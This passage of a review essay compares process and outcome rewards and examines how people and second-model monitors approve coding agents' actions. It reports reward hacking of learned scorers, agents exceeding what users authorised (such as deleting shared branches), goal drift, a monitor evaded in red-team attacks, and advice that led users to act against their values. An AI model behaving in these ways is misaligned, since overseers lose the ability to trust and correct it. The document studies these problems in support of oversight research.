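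A rollout score can be too high for a wrong step or too low for a correct one. If a step contains an arithmetic mistake and the model corrects it in one of the eight continuations, the hard score is 1. If a step is correct but the model can finish the problem from there only 20% of the time, there is a 0.8⁸ (about 17%) chance that all eight continuations fail and the step scores 0.

These scores can still be useful in training. Wang and colleagues used them as the reward and raised one model's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when the reward came from an outcome scorer. But Gao and colleagues found that adding up scores of this kind can teach a model to pad its solutions.

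Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), from the team behind the Qwen models, compared all three sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They had each scorer choose the best of eight solutions and checked whether the chosen solution's final answer was correct. They also had each scorer find the first wrong step in a solution, if there was one, and combined its accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions into one score out of 100.

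| Source of labels | Solutions labelled | Right answer chosen | Finding the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |

The two tests rank the scorers in opposite orders. The three scorers differed little at choosing answers, and taking the most common answer did slightly better than any of them, at 66.2%. They differed widely at finding mistakes, where the scorer trained on people's labels did best with less than a third as much data as the others. A developer who tested only final answers could therefore pick the scorer that was worst at finding mistakes.

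Zhang and colleagues also found that several published scorers gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. They suggest that these scorers had shifted towards scoring outcomes because developers selected them by how often they picked right answers.

To fix this, they kept only solutions for which rollouts and a model judge agreed on where the first mistake was, which left about 40% of the data. A scorer trained this way on a larger collection reached 73.5 on finding mistakes. But when a solution had a right answer and a faulty step, the scorer found the fault only 53.9% of the time. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, scored 87.9 on finding mistakes without any such training, so a capable judge can be better than a specialised scorer.

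Later methods make the three sources even harder to tell apart. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a model to reason about each step before judging it, but derives the verdicts it trains on from final answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a step judge from outcome labels alone, and notes that earlier scorers of this kind often failed to locate mistakes. A step score with written reasons looks more like approval, but a scorer's output doesn't show whether it learned from judgments of steps or from results.

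### Rewards that a program can check

In 2025, developers of reasoning models turned mainly to outcome supervision. The best-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. Software checked both, and for coding problems it ran the model's code against a set of tests.

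For each question, the model writes 16 solutions. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each solution's reward with the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose all 16 solutions have the right format, and the 4 with the correct answer earn 1 point more than the others. The advantage is then about 1.73 for each correct solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. GRPO applies the same advantage to every word of a solution, so it reinforces a pointless or mistaken line in a correct solution as much as the line that solved the problem.

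This crude method raised accuracy on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when researchers took the most common of 16 answers. The model also began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had scored it for doing so.

DeepSeek tried process scorers and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons. General reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, and a model trained against a learned step scorer finds ways to exploit it, so developers must keep retraining the scorer. For similar reasons, DeepSeek avoided learned outcome scorers on reasoning tasks. It also suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, which resembles Ngo's argument about teaching an agent new strategies.

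Outcome supervision became dominant partly because results in mathematics and programming are easy to check and hard to fake. This is less true of the tasks people give to a general assistant. For those, DeepSeek used models trained to score helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer training with them risked reward hacking.

R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the text easier to follow but slightly lowered performance, so rewarding reasoning that people prefer did have an alignment tax in this case.

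Researchers still disagree about whether rewarding final answers produces sound reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that it indirectly does, and uses another model to look for faulty steps even in solutions with correct answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) is more cautious, as its title shows. The two claims are compatible because training can make sound reasoning more common without ensuring it.

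Checking the final answer is of little use for proofs, where the reasoning is the result. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a model to find faults in whole proofs and used a second round of checking to catch faults that the model had invented. The model that wrote the proofs learned to fix any faults it found in a proof before submitting it. DeepSeek had given up learned scorers for answers, but returned to one for proofs because they had no simple answer to check.

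### When outcome data are nearly as good

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that when an agent learns from a fixed collection of past trajectories, step scores can have less of an advantage over a single total than they appear to. The advantage looks large because step scores seem to contain much more information.

Their method looks for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals. Suppose a task has two steps. The agent first chooses A or B, both of which lead to the same state, and then chooses C or D. The recorded totals are 5 for A then C, 3 for A then D, and 4 for B then C. C is therefore worth 2 more than D, so B then D must be worth 2, even though nobody has tried it. We can't work out exactly what A or C is worth from these totals, but the agent doesn't need to know that to choose the best sequence.

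The coverage condition is that the records must include the situations and actions that the new policy would use, and include them often enough. They need not include them in the same combinations. The relevant number, *C*, is the largest value of

how often the new policy takes an action in a state / how often the records show it

Suppose a task has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, and earlier choices don't affect the state. If the records come from random choices and the new policy always takes the first action, *C* is 1 / 0.5 = 2. If the records had to cover whole trajectories, the corresponding ratio would be 2²⁰, or about a million.

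With *n* recorded trajectories of *H* steps, the error in estimating the new policy's total reward is at most proportional to

*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* / *n*)

apart from a term that grows slowly with the number of reward functions considered. Keeping this limit the same when a task becomes twice as long takes eight times as many trajectories. "Nearly as good" therefore means that outcome data don't become exponentially worse as tasks get longer, though developers may still need much more of them.

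The condition is hard to meet for language models. If each word is an action, the state contains all the text so far, so different beginnings never lead to the same state. In the example, C after A and C after B would be separate cases, and we could learn nothing from the records about B then D. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states and actions then amounts to coverage of whole trajectories. The proof also doesn't apply to agents that collect new data as they learn. For those, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies problems that are easy with feedback on each step but hard with only a total score.

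Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a step reward without changing which policy is best. Using a Q-function instead can lose at least a third of the highest possible total reward, for the same reason that the delivery robot never hands over its parcel.

The theorem's most important assumption for the choice between approval and outcomes is that the true step rewards add up to the outcome. Under this assumption, both kinds of data describe the same target, and the theorem compares only how much data each needs. It doesn't cover cases where an engineer objects to a deletion because the agent didn't ask the other team first. If the recorded total leaves out that objection, no amount of outcome data will reveal it.

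### Agents trained on both

Steps are harder to score when an agent uses tools or websites. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a single action, unlike a line of mathematics, often isn't clearly right or wrong, so developers estimate its value from what eventually happens. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using a learned step scorer as the main reward, because the agent can exploit the scorer's errors. Several recent methods therefore use the outcome to judge whether an attempt was good, and use step scores only to divide the credit among its steps.

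Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, describe one called TASPO. It works roughly like this:

1. The agent attempts a task eight times, and GRPO gives each attempt an advantage based on its result.
2. Another model studies the successful attempts and writes guidance, such as what must happen before a certain action can work.
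3. It keeps only the guidance that fits what happened in the attempt being scored.
4. The training program calculates how much more likely the agent would have been to take each action if it had read the guidance.
5. Actions that the guidance supports get more of the credit for a success, or less of the blame for a failure.

For each action,

new advantage = advantage of the attempt × *w*

where the weights *w* are positive, stay close to 1 and average 1 over the attempt. Suppose an attempt with an advantage of 1 has three actions with weights of 1.3, 1 and 0.7. They receive 1.3, 1 and 0.7 instead of 1 each. In a failed attempt with an advantage of −1, the best-supported action might receive −0.7 and the worst −1.3.

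Yang and colleagues tested TASPO on household tasks in a text-based world, questions that require searching, and online shopping. Across three models, it scored an average of 10.6 percentage points higher than GRPO with the same number of attempts. The gains varied widely, from about 1 point on search questions to 27 points on household tasks with the smallest model. They also compared ways of using the step signal on the household tasks:

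| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 75.0% |
| Step signal only | 28.1% |
| Both, as separate objectives | 81.7% |
| Step signal used to divide the outcome's credit | 87.9% |

Combining the two produces a large gain, but the details are uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, the first and last figures are 74.2% and 86.3%, and the draft leaves two of the method's settings blank. Another combined method, OPID, did as well or better in some tests.

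The poor result for the step signal alone is weak evidence against approval, because the signal came from changes in the agent's own probabilities when it read a hint, not from an overseer's judgment of its actions. Those probabilities can change even when the action isn't sensible. In MONA's experiments, where approval came from an explicit standard for good steps, agents trained without credit from later results still learned their tasks.

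TASPO's success also isn't evidence that overseers would approve of what its agents do, because the experiments measured whether agents finished tasks. The method can't penalize a bad action in a successful attempt. Suppose the agent that deletes slow tests ends up with a fast and reliable set, but removes another team's test without asking. If the attempt has an advantage of 1 and that deletion gets a weight of 0.7, training still makes the agent more likely to repeat it, although an overseer who objected would want a negative score. Similarly, a sensible action in a failed attempt always gets a negative score, just as people marked down a surgeon's reasonable decision when the patient died.

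*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives an exact condition for step rewards not to harm the outcome: every action that is best for the total step reward must also be best for the final result. A designer who cares only about results should want this condition to hold. But if overseers object to some effective actions, step rewards based on their approval have to break it, and the overseers may then prefer a lower success rate.

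Testing approval as a target would require tasks in which the most effective action is sometimes unacceptable. Overseers would rate the steps without knowing the results, and researchers would report both how often agents succeeded and how often overseers endorsed their steps. Uesato and colleagues came closest by counting wrong steps separately from wrong answers. But they chose a subject in which the two usually occur together, and they expect outcome supervision to encourage good steps less in other areas, such as those where manipulating users can raise reported satisfaction.

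## What deployed agents must ask and how people answer

AI agents that write code or book travel often have to choose between an effective action and one their users would accept. Their developers publish rules for these cases, which are evidence of the alignment target the developers have in mind. The products also record what people approve, and these records show how approval works in practice.

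### What the published rules ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document on how their models should behave, and train the models to follow it. Anthropic's is *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. Both mix rules about actions with aims for outcomes:

| | Claude's Constitution | Model Spec, October 2026 |
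|---|---|---|
| Limits on actions | Some things Claude must never do | Firm safety boundaries |
| Good results | The user's final goals and long-term wellbeing | The foreseeable consequences of an action |
| Permission and oversight | Claude must not undermine people who are entitled to stop it | The model must not treat a predicted wish as a decision |

Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, because rules can lead to poor results in cases nobody foresaw. Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider the "deeper motivations or objectives" behind a request as well as the request itself. But Claude shouldn't do everything that would serve those goals. A user who asks it to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, but Claude should point out any other bugs it notices, not necessarily fix them.

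When these aims conflict, oversight generally comes first. If people with the proper authority tell Claude to stop an action, it should not undermine them, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". An agent that aimed only at good outcomes would carry on whenever it was sure enough that stopping would do harm. Anthropic justifies this rule by its outcomes, much as a rule consequentialist would, because training is imperfect and people need to be able to correct a model that turns out to have harmful values.

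OpenAI combines the two targets in its principle of minimising harm, which means both respecting firm boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also expects agents to "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

The revised Model Spec, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also rejects two simple versions of approval. OpenAI doesn't want a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", because such a model would fail in cases the user hadn't fully anticipated. It also doesn't want a model that privately decides what someone really wants. In OpenAI's example, the model can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user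 will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

Christiano's approval-directed agent would predict how the user would rate sending the email if they thought about it for hours, and wouldn't send it if the predicted rating was low. Under OpenAI's rule, the model warns the user and then lets them decide, so they may send an email they later regret.

The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), had detailed rules on when an agent needs permission. The agent and the user had to share an understanding of what the agent could do, which side effects were acceptable, and when it had to stop and ask. In one example, an assistant confirms the terms of a business trip to London, including a $4,000 budget, before booking anything. The agent had to keep to the agreed terms even if breaking them "seems to be in the user's best interest". If a much better flight brought the total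 to $4,050, the agent would have to ask, even if it correctly predicted that the user would say yes.

OpenAI also told its models to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. For example, an assistant asked to delete old promotional emails should offer to archive them instead. Users couldn't override this principle in the 2025 version of these instructions. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version lets users explicitly override it, but considers the two versions similar overall.

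Both companies have said that their models don't always follow these documents, so the rules are better evidence of what developers want than of what agents do.

### Asking about a command, a plan or a rule

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has several ways to get approval:

- It can show the user a single command or file edit and wait for a yes or no.
- It can present a plan before it starts work.
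- It can follow a standing permission, such as a rule that it may always run a certain program.
- It can have a second AI model check each action in place of the user.

The first three roughly match approval of steps, plans and policies. The last changes who gives the approval.

Claude Code used to ask before every command or file edit unless the user changed the settings. In August 2026, Anthropic made checks by a second model the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). OpenAI has a similar mode in Codex, its programming agent. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), its always-on agents, called dots, also have a separate check before they act, and users can give them custom rules.

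### How often people approve and interrupt

When Claude Code asks users to approve a single action, they nearly always agree. They accepted 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August 2026 post. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented.

Users turned down plans 13 times as often as single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. But plans may also be wrong more often than routine commands, and people may reject a plan just to ask for changes. To find out whether people judge plans better, researchers would have to plant the same fault in a plan and in a command, and count how often people noticed it in each.

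Approving a plan also doesn't determine what the agent will do. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a review of research on human oversight, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite work by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers who supervised coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. If an agent plans to delete duplicate tests but later treats two merely similar tests as duplicates, an engineer who read the plan carefully would still miss the mistake.

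Many users have reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see.

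In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people's supervision of Claude Code changes as they gain experience with it. A summary, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, reports that experienced users more often let the agent run without approving each action, but also interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without such approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 or more. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users. A turn is the work the agent does after a user's message until it stops.

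Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as interrupting when something seems unusual, but the increase in interruptions from 5% to 9% doesn't prove that they notice more problems. Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. People who found the agent unreliable may also have given up long before their 750th session. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, adds that Claude Code's default at the time was to ask about every action, so some of the change may just reflect users adjusting the settings to suit them.

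Interrupting an agent also gives less protection than refusing a command, because the agent may have already deleted a file that a refusal would have saved. Interrupting in time is harder during long turns, because the user has to keep watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

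A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of an agent's commands are harmless and useful, an attentive user will approve 97% of them. To measure attention, researchers need to know which commands are dangerous.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it didn't run anything harmful.) Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Its published totals give this breakdown:

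| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the automatic check would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands. The check alone stopped 937, so the testers would have added only about half a percentage point to the share stopped.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains some of this drop, although people who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach 50. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

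The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a mistake. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful or led them to assume that nothing bad could happen. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business customers who use the automatic check submit about 25% more code changes. People with their own files at stake would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they would have to catch more than six times that share to match the automatic check.

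### Approval by a second model

The automatic check works roughly like this:

1. Claude Code allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits within the project, which the user can review later.
2. A second model makes a quick yes-or-no judgment about most other actions, and blocks an action if in doubt.
3. If it flags an action, it considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step.
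4. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so the agent couldn't use them to persuade the second model to approve something dangerous. Farquhar and colleagues had noted the same risk for human overseers. The second model also doesn't receive the results of commands, so it may lack information it needs. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the second model can't check whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

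The model has to judge whether the user authorised an action, which is separate from whether the action would help. In one case Anthropic recorded, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a program. The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The automatic check is designed to block such a deletion because the request was vague and the action was irreversible.

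Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. It might treat a request to tidy up some code changes as permission to overwrite the shared record of those changes, or treat one earlier approval as permission for a similar action later. These are real cases of the errors Byrnes and Demski expected from a learned substitute for the overseer.

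False alarms matter less when an agent receives them than when a person does. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. At these rates, the check would block about 8 of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A person who saw five false alarms for every real one might start ignoring the alarms, but an agent usually just has to try another way.

Anthropic later strengthened the check with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that designed attacks to get past it. The share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment with paid testers gives reason to doubt that an ordinary permission prompt is enough for that review, though people might read prompts more carefully if they saw fewer of them.

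### Fatigue and lost skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an agent gradually makes people worse at supervising. Users supervise the agent while trying to get their own work done. To judge a command properly, they have to remember the agent's plan, know what it has already done, and foresee what the command could affect. People usually make routine decisions quickly and from habit, and they struggle to switch to slow, careful reasoning in the middle of a task.

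People can also lose the skills they need to supervise an agent. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", which is that as a system does more of the work, its operators become less prepared to step in when it fails. An engineer who spends a year approving deletions without writing any tests may become worse at recognising which tests matter. Expertise doesn't always prevent this dependence. The review mentions experienced developers who relied too much on an agent when working in an unfamiliar programming language.

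Removing prompts may reduce fatigue but worsen the loss of skill, because users are then even less involved in the work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend making people slow down at important points, rotating reviewers, and helping them stay in practice. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, however, warned that asking about trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". Agents can follow both pieces of advice by asking only about important actions, but someone has to decide in advance which actions those are.

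The evidence for lasting harm from coding agents is weaker than the evidence that people miss dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues are arguing for a position, and much of the research they cite concerns other kinds of automation or relies on self-reports. They say the evidence on how people engage with coding agents is early.

### What an approval log records

A log can record that someone approved a command at a certain time, but not whether they understood it. In Anthropic's experiment, 910 testers approved a dangerous command, and a log would record those clicks the same way as careful approvals.

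Other forms of approval leave even less evidence. A user who doesn't interrupt a 45-minute turn may have watched it and been satisfied, or may have been away. A standing permission records one decision, perhaps made months before the action it allowed. When a second model approves an action, the log contains no judgment by the user.

Refusals are also hard to interpret. Suppose an agent asks about 10,000 commands, 10 of which are dangerous, and users refuse 3% overall. If they catch dangerous commands at the same rate as in the experiment, only one or two of their 300 refusals will stop a dangerous command. Users may have refused the rest because they disliked the agent's approach or wanted to do the work themselves.

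These gaps matter if developers train on the logs. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces the results of poor oversight. If a developer labeled every approved command in Anthropic's experiment as good, that would include 86% of the dangerous ones. An agent trained on such data would learn what people let through, which may be very different from what they would approve after the hours of thought Christiano had in mind.

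Developers could get better information by occasionally planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous command, as the vendor did, and giving less weight to approvals from users who miss it. This would test attention more than understanding, because a user can recognise an obviously destructive command without following the agent's work. To test understanding, developers could sometimes ask users to predict what a command will change before approving it, then compare the prediction with what the command does. These questions also interrupt users, so developers would have to ask them rarely, or users might start answering out of habit too.

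## What follows after people accept an AI system's work

An approval log ends when someone accepts an action, so researchers have to follow the work afterwards to find out whether approved steps add up to a result people don't want. Strong evidence would show that people accepted each step, that they later objected to the combined result, and that no single step had a fault they would have caught by checking it carefully.

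No published study seems to show all of this. People accepted the work in studies of open-source software, in conversations with Claude, and when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it soon withdrew. In the benchmarks, a program carries the agent's work forward without anyone approving it.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with an AI agent that can change many files at once. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. It dates each adoption from the project's first Cursor configuration file. Suppose code complexity rises from 1,000 to 1,100 in the comparison projects and from 1,000 to 1,562 in a Cursor project. The estimated effect of Cursor is then 1,562 / 1,100, an increase of 42%.

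In the first month, Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. The lasting changes were an average rise of 42% in complexity, a score for how hard code is to understand, and a 30% rise in warnings from a program that looks for likely faults.

Much of this came from having more code. In a model that accounted for project size, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. Developers presumably wanted at least some of the extra code, so the 42% overstates the harm.

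The measures are also indirect. Warnings can be false alarms, and complexity scores were designed for human-written code. He et al. found that projects with more warnings and complexity grow more slowly afterwards, which suggests that the measures reflect a real burden. But by their estimate, complexity would have to at least triple to cancel Cursor's effect on speed. He et al. think many developers also got frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it.

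Developers may have adopted Cursor because they were already planning a burst of work. To reduce this problem, He and colleagues matched projects that adopted Cursor with projects that didn't but had similar earlier activity, and found no sign that the two groups were diverging before adoption. The effects on quality were larger in projects where Cursor users did most of the work, as we would expect if Cursor caused them.

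*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found a similar pattern in projects that started accepting work from more independent agents. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%. Large gains in speed appeared only where the agent was the project's first visible AI tool.

Developers in the Cursor study kept the code, but He and colleagues couldn't see which lines the agent had written or how carefully anyone had read them. At least half the projects had three contributors or fewer, so there may often have been no one else to review a change. The researchers didn't ask developers whether they regretted the result. A small team might willingly accept more complex code in return for new features.

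Complexity can build up through changes that each seem acceptable, just as protection can be lost when an engineer approves many small deletions. But He and colleagues also advise reviewers to check whether simpler code would do the same job. If simpler versions existed, reviewing each change carefully could have prevented some of the increase in complexity.

### Code that people merged

A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject, so it gives a clearer record of acceptance. A study cited by He and colleagues found that maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written by Claude Code.

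When maintainers undo a change they had merged, it is fairly direct evidence that they no longer want it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studied 37,623 pull requests by five programming agents, along with a matched set by people. Maintainers undid 11.5% of the human changes, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin. These figures are evidence against the idea that people generally regret accepting code from agents, but they don't prove that Codex is more reliable than people, because the agents may have received different kinds of work.

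Agent-written code also seems to last. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects, and found that people changed agents' code no sooner than human code in the same projects, and for similar reasons. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that agents' code disappeared at about the same rate as human code, but that its rate of corrections was 49% higher. Differences in what the studies count may explain part of the disagreement, since some count any later change to a file and others count only changes to particular lines.

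People can merge a pull request without reading it closely. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, but if one of these changes has a fault, a careful reader might well have caught it.

Low rates of reversal also can't rule out drift. If each deletion of a test seems harmless, the engineer has no reason to reverse it, even when the test suite as a whole has become too weak. To detect this, researchers would have to ask maintainers about the state of the project as well as what happened to each change.

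*Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomised trial, comes closer to measuring the later burden. Developers extended code that other people had written with or without AI help, and the trial found no reliable evidence that AI help made the code harder or easier to extend. But it tested only one handover, so it couldn't show what happens after dozens.

### Agents that extend their own code

Benchmarks can follow many more steps. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems, split into 196 stages called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets new requirements and its own earlier code. For example, an agent builds a tool that searches Python files, then has to add other programming languages and more complicated kinds of search. Hidden tests check whether the program works.

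One measure of quality is erosion, which is high when a few complicated functions (named blocks of code) contain most of a program's complexity. Each function gets a weight:

complexity × √(number of lines)

Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function weighs 200 and the ten small ones weigh 200 in total, so erosion is 0.5. If the agent adds a feature by expanding the large function to a complexity of 30 and 144 lines, its weight becomes 360 and erosion rises to 0.64.

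Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts and in 53% of 473 human projects, though usually more slowly in the human projects. The comparison is imperfect because the agents started with nothing, while many of the human projects were already established, and new programs may change shape faster.

For agents, erosion rose by an average of 0.026 per checkpoint, so seven extensions would add about 0.18. Nobody reviewed the code, but a reviewer might have accepted each increase and still disliked the result. A reviewer who ran the tests would have had a simpler reason to refuse the code, since even the best agent in the paper, GPT 5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of checkpoints. GPT 6 Astra reached 16.3% on a later leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*. These scores are strict because an early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail.

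Instructions improved the code's initial quality more than they slowed its decline. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT 5.5 which bad habits to avoid, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but it passed every test at only 9.2% of checkpoints. In most cases, quality still got worse as the programs grew. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links written instructions kept in real projects to a smaller loss of quality after people adopt agents, so such guidance may still be worthwhile.

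### Documents after twenty edits

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and music. They gave each model pairs of edits that should cancel out and return the original document. In one pair, the model splits an organisation's accounts into files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models had lost an average of about 25% of the content.

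The averages look like drift. GPT 5.4 kept 71.5% of the content, which is what would remain if it lost about 3.3% in every round trip. That rate is close to the 3% cuts the engineer approves in the earlier example.

But individual documents usually declined more abruptly. A model would often return a document almost unchanged for several rounds, then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single round. For GPT 5.4, round trips that lost at least 10 points accounted for 81% of the total loss. Laban and colleagues therefore reject the idea that the models fail through many small errors.

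Someone who compared the document before and after one of these failures would have a good chance of noticing it. A reader who only skimmed the new version might miss it, because the best models mostly changed content instead of deleting it, and a wrong number is harder to spot than a missing page. Laban and colleagues point out that people who delegate work may lack the time or expertise to check it.

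The test has no user who approves edits or asks for corrections, so the loss is probably smaller in supervised work. The loss also varies greatly by field. In Python, 17 of the 19 models made almost no errors. These results may go out of date quickly, since the tested version of GPT-4o, which came out 16 months before GPT 5.4, kept only 14.7% of the content overall.

### Keeping to a goal

Researchers call it "goal drift" when an agent departs from its instructions over time, whether or not anyone approves its actions. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found some drift in every agent it tested, especially when the agents faced pressure to change course during long tasks.

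*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. The agent manages a fund in a simulated stock market. Its instructions are to maximise profit, but other messages urge it to reduce emissions. If it invests its whole budget, its drift score is the share of the money in the wrong stocks. Over 30 steps, only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted noticeably.

The newer models were less reliable when they inherited another model's mistakes. Menon and colleagues had them take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, and several continued to drift. In a related test, the agent first had to reduce emissions and then switch to maximising profit. Many models that took over after the switch invested new money correctly but failed to sell the environmental stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought.

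An overseer who judged only the new purchases would have approved them and missed the problem with the old holdings, which a look at the whole portfolio would have revealed. This overseer is hypothetical, but the example shows how the unit of approval can hide a fault. The findings may not apply to other tasks, because each stock-market experiment used only ten random set-ups and a simulated emergency room gave different results.

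### Claude users who regretted a message

Evidence of regret comes from conversations in which people asked Claude for personal advice. Sharma and colleagues used an AI classifier to study 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About 720 (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief because of the conversation, and about 270 (0.018%) showed signs that the user had acted against their own values because of it.

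In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude wrote or helped write. Many then expressed regret, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". Some said the message had damaged the relationship.

Sharma and colleagues took the ratings mentioned in the discussion of hindsight feedback from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations. Risky conversations had high ratings, while those in which users seemed to have acted against their values had low ones. These were different conversations, so the ratings don't show that people approved of the advice and then changed their minds. The signs of harm also often included expressions of regret, so we would expect low ratings partly because of how the researchers selected the cases.

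Researchers would need two ratings from the same person, one before acting on the advice and one after, to measure a change of mind. They would also need to hear from people whose messages went well. People may not return to tell Claude that a message succeeded or that they regret sending it. The 0.018% figure therefore probably understates harm, and it doesn't show what share of people who follow such advice regret it.

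Selection could also affect the ratings, because few people rate a conversation and those who do may not be typical users. Many of the users in the risky conversations were looking for agreement or instructions. They might have given a high rating to any answer that provided what they wanted, whatever its later effects.

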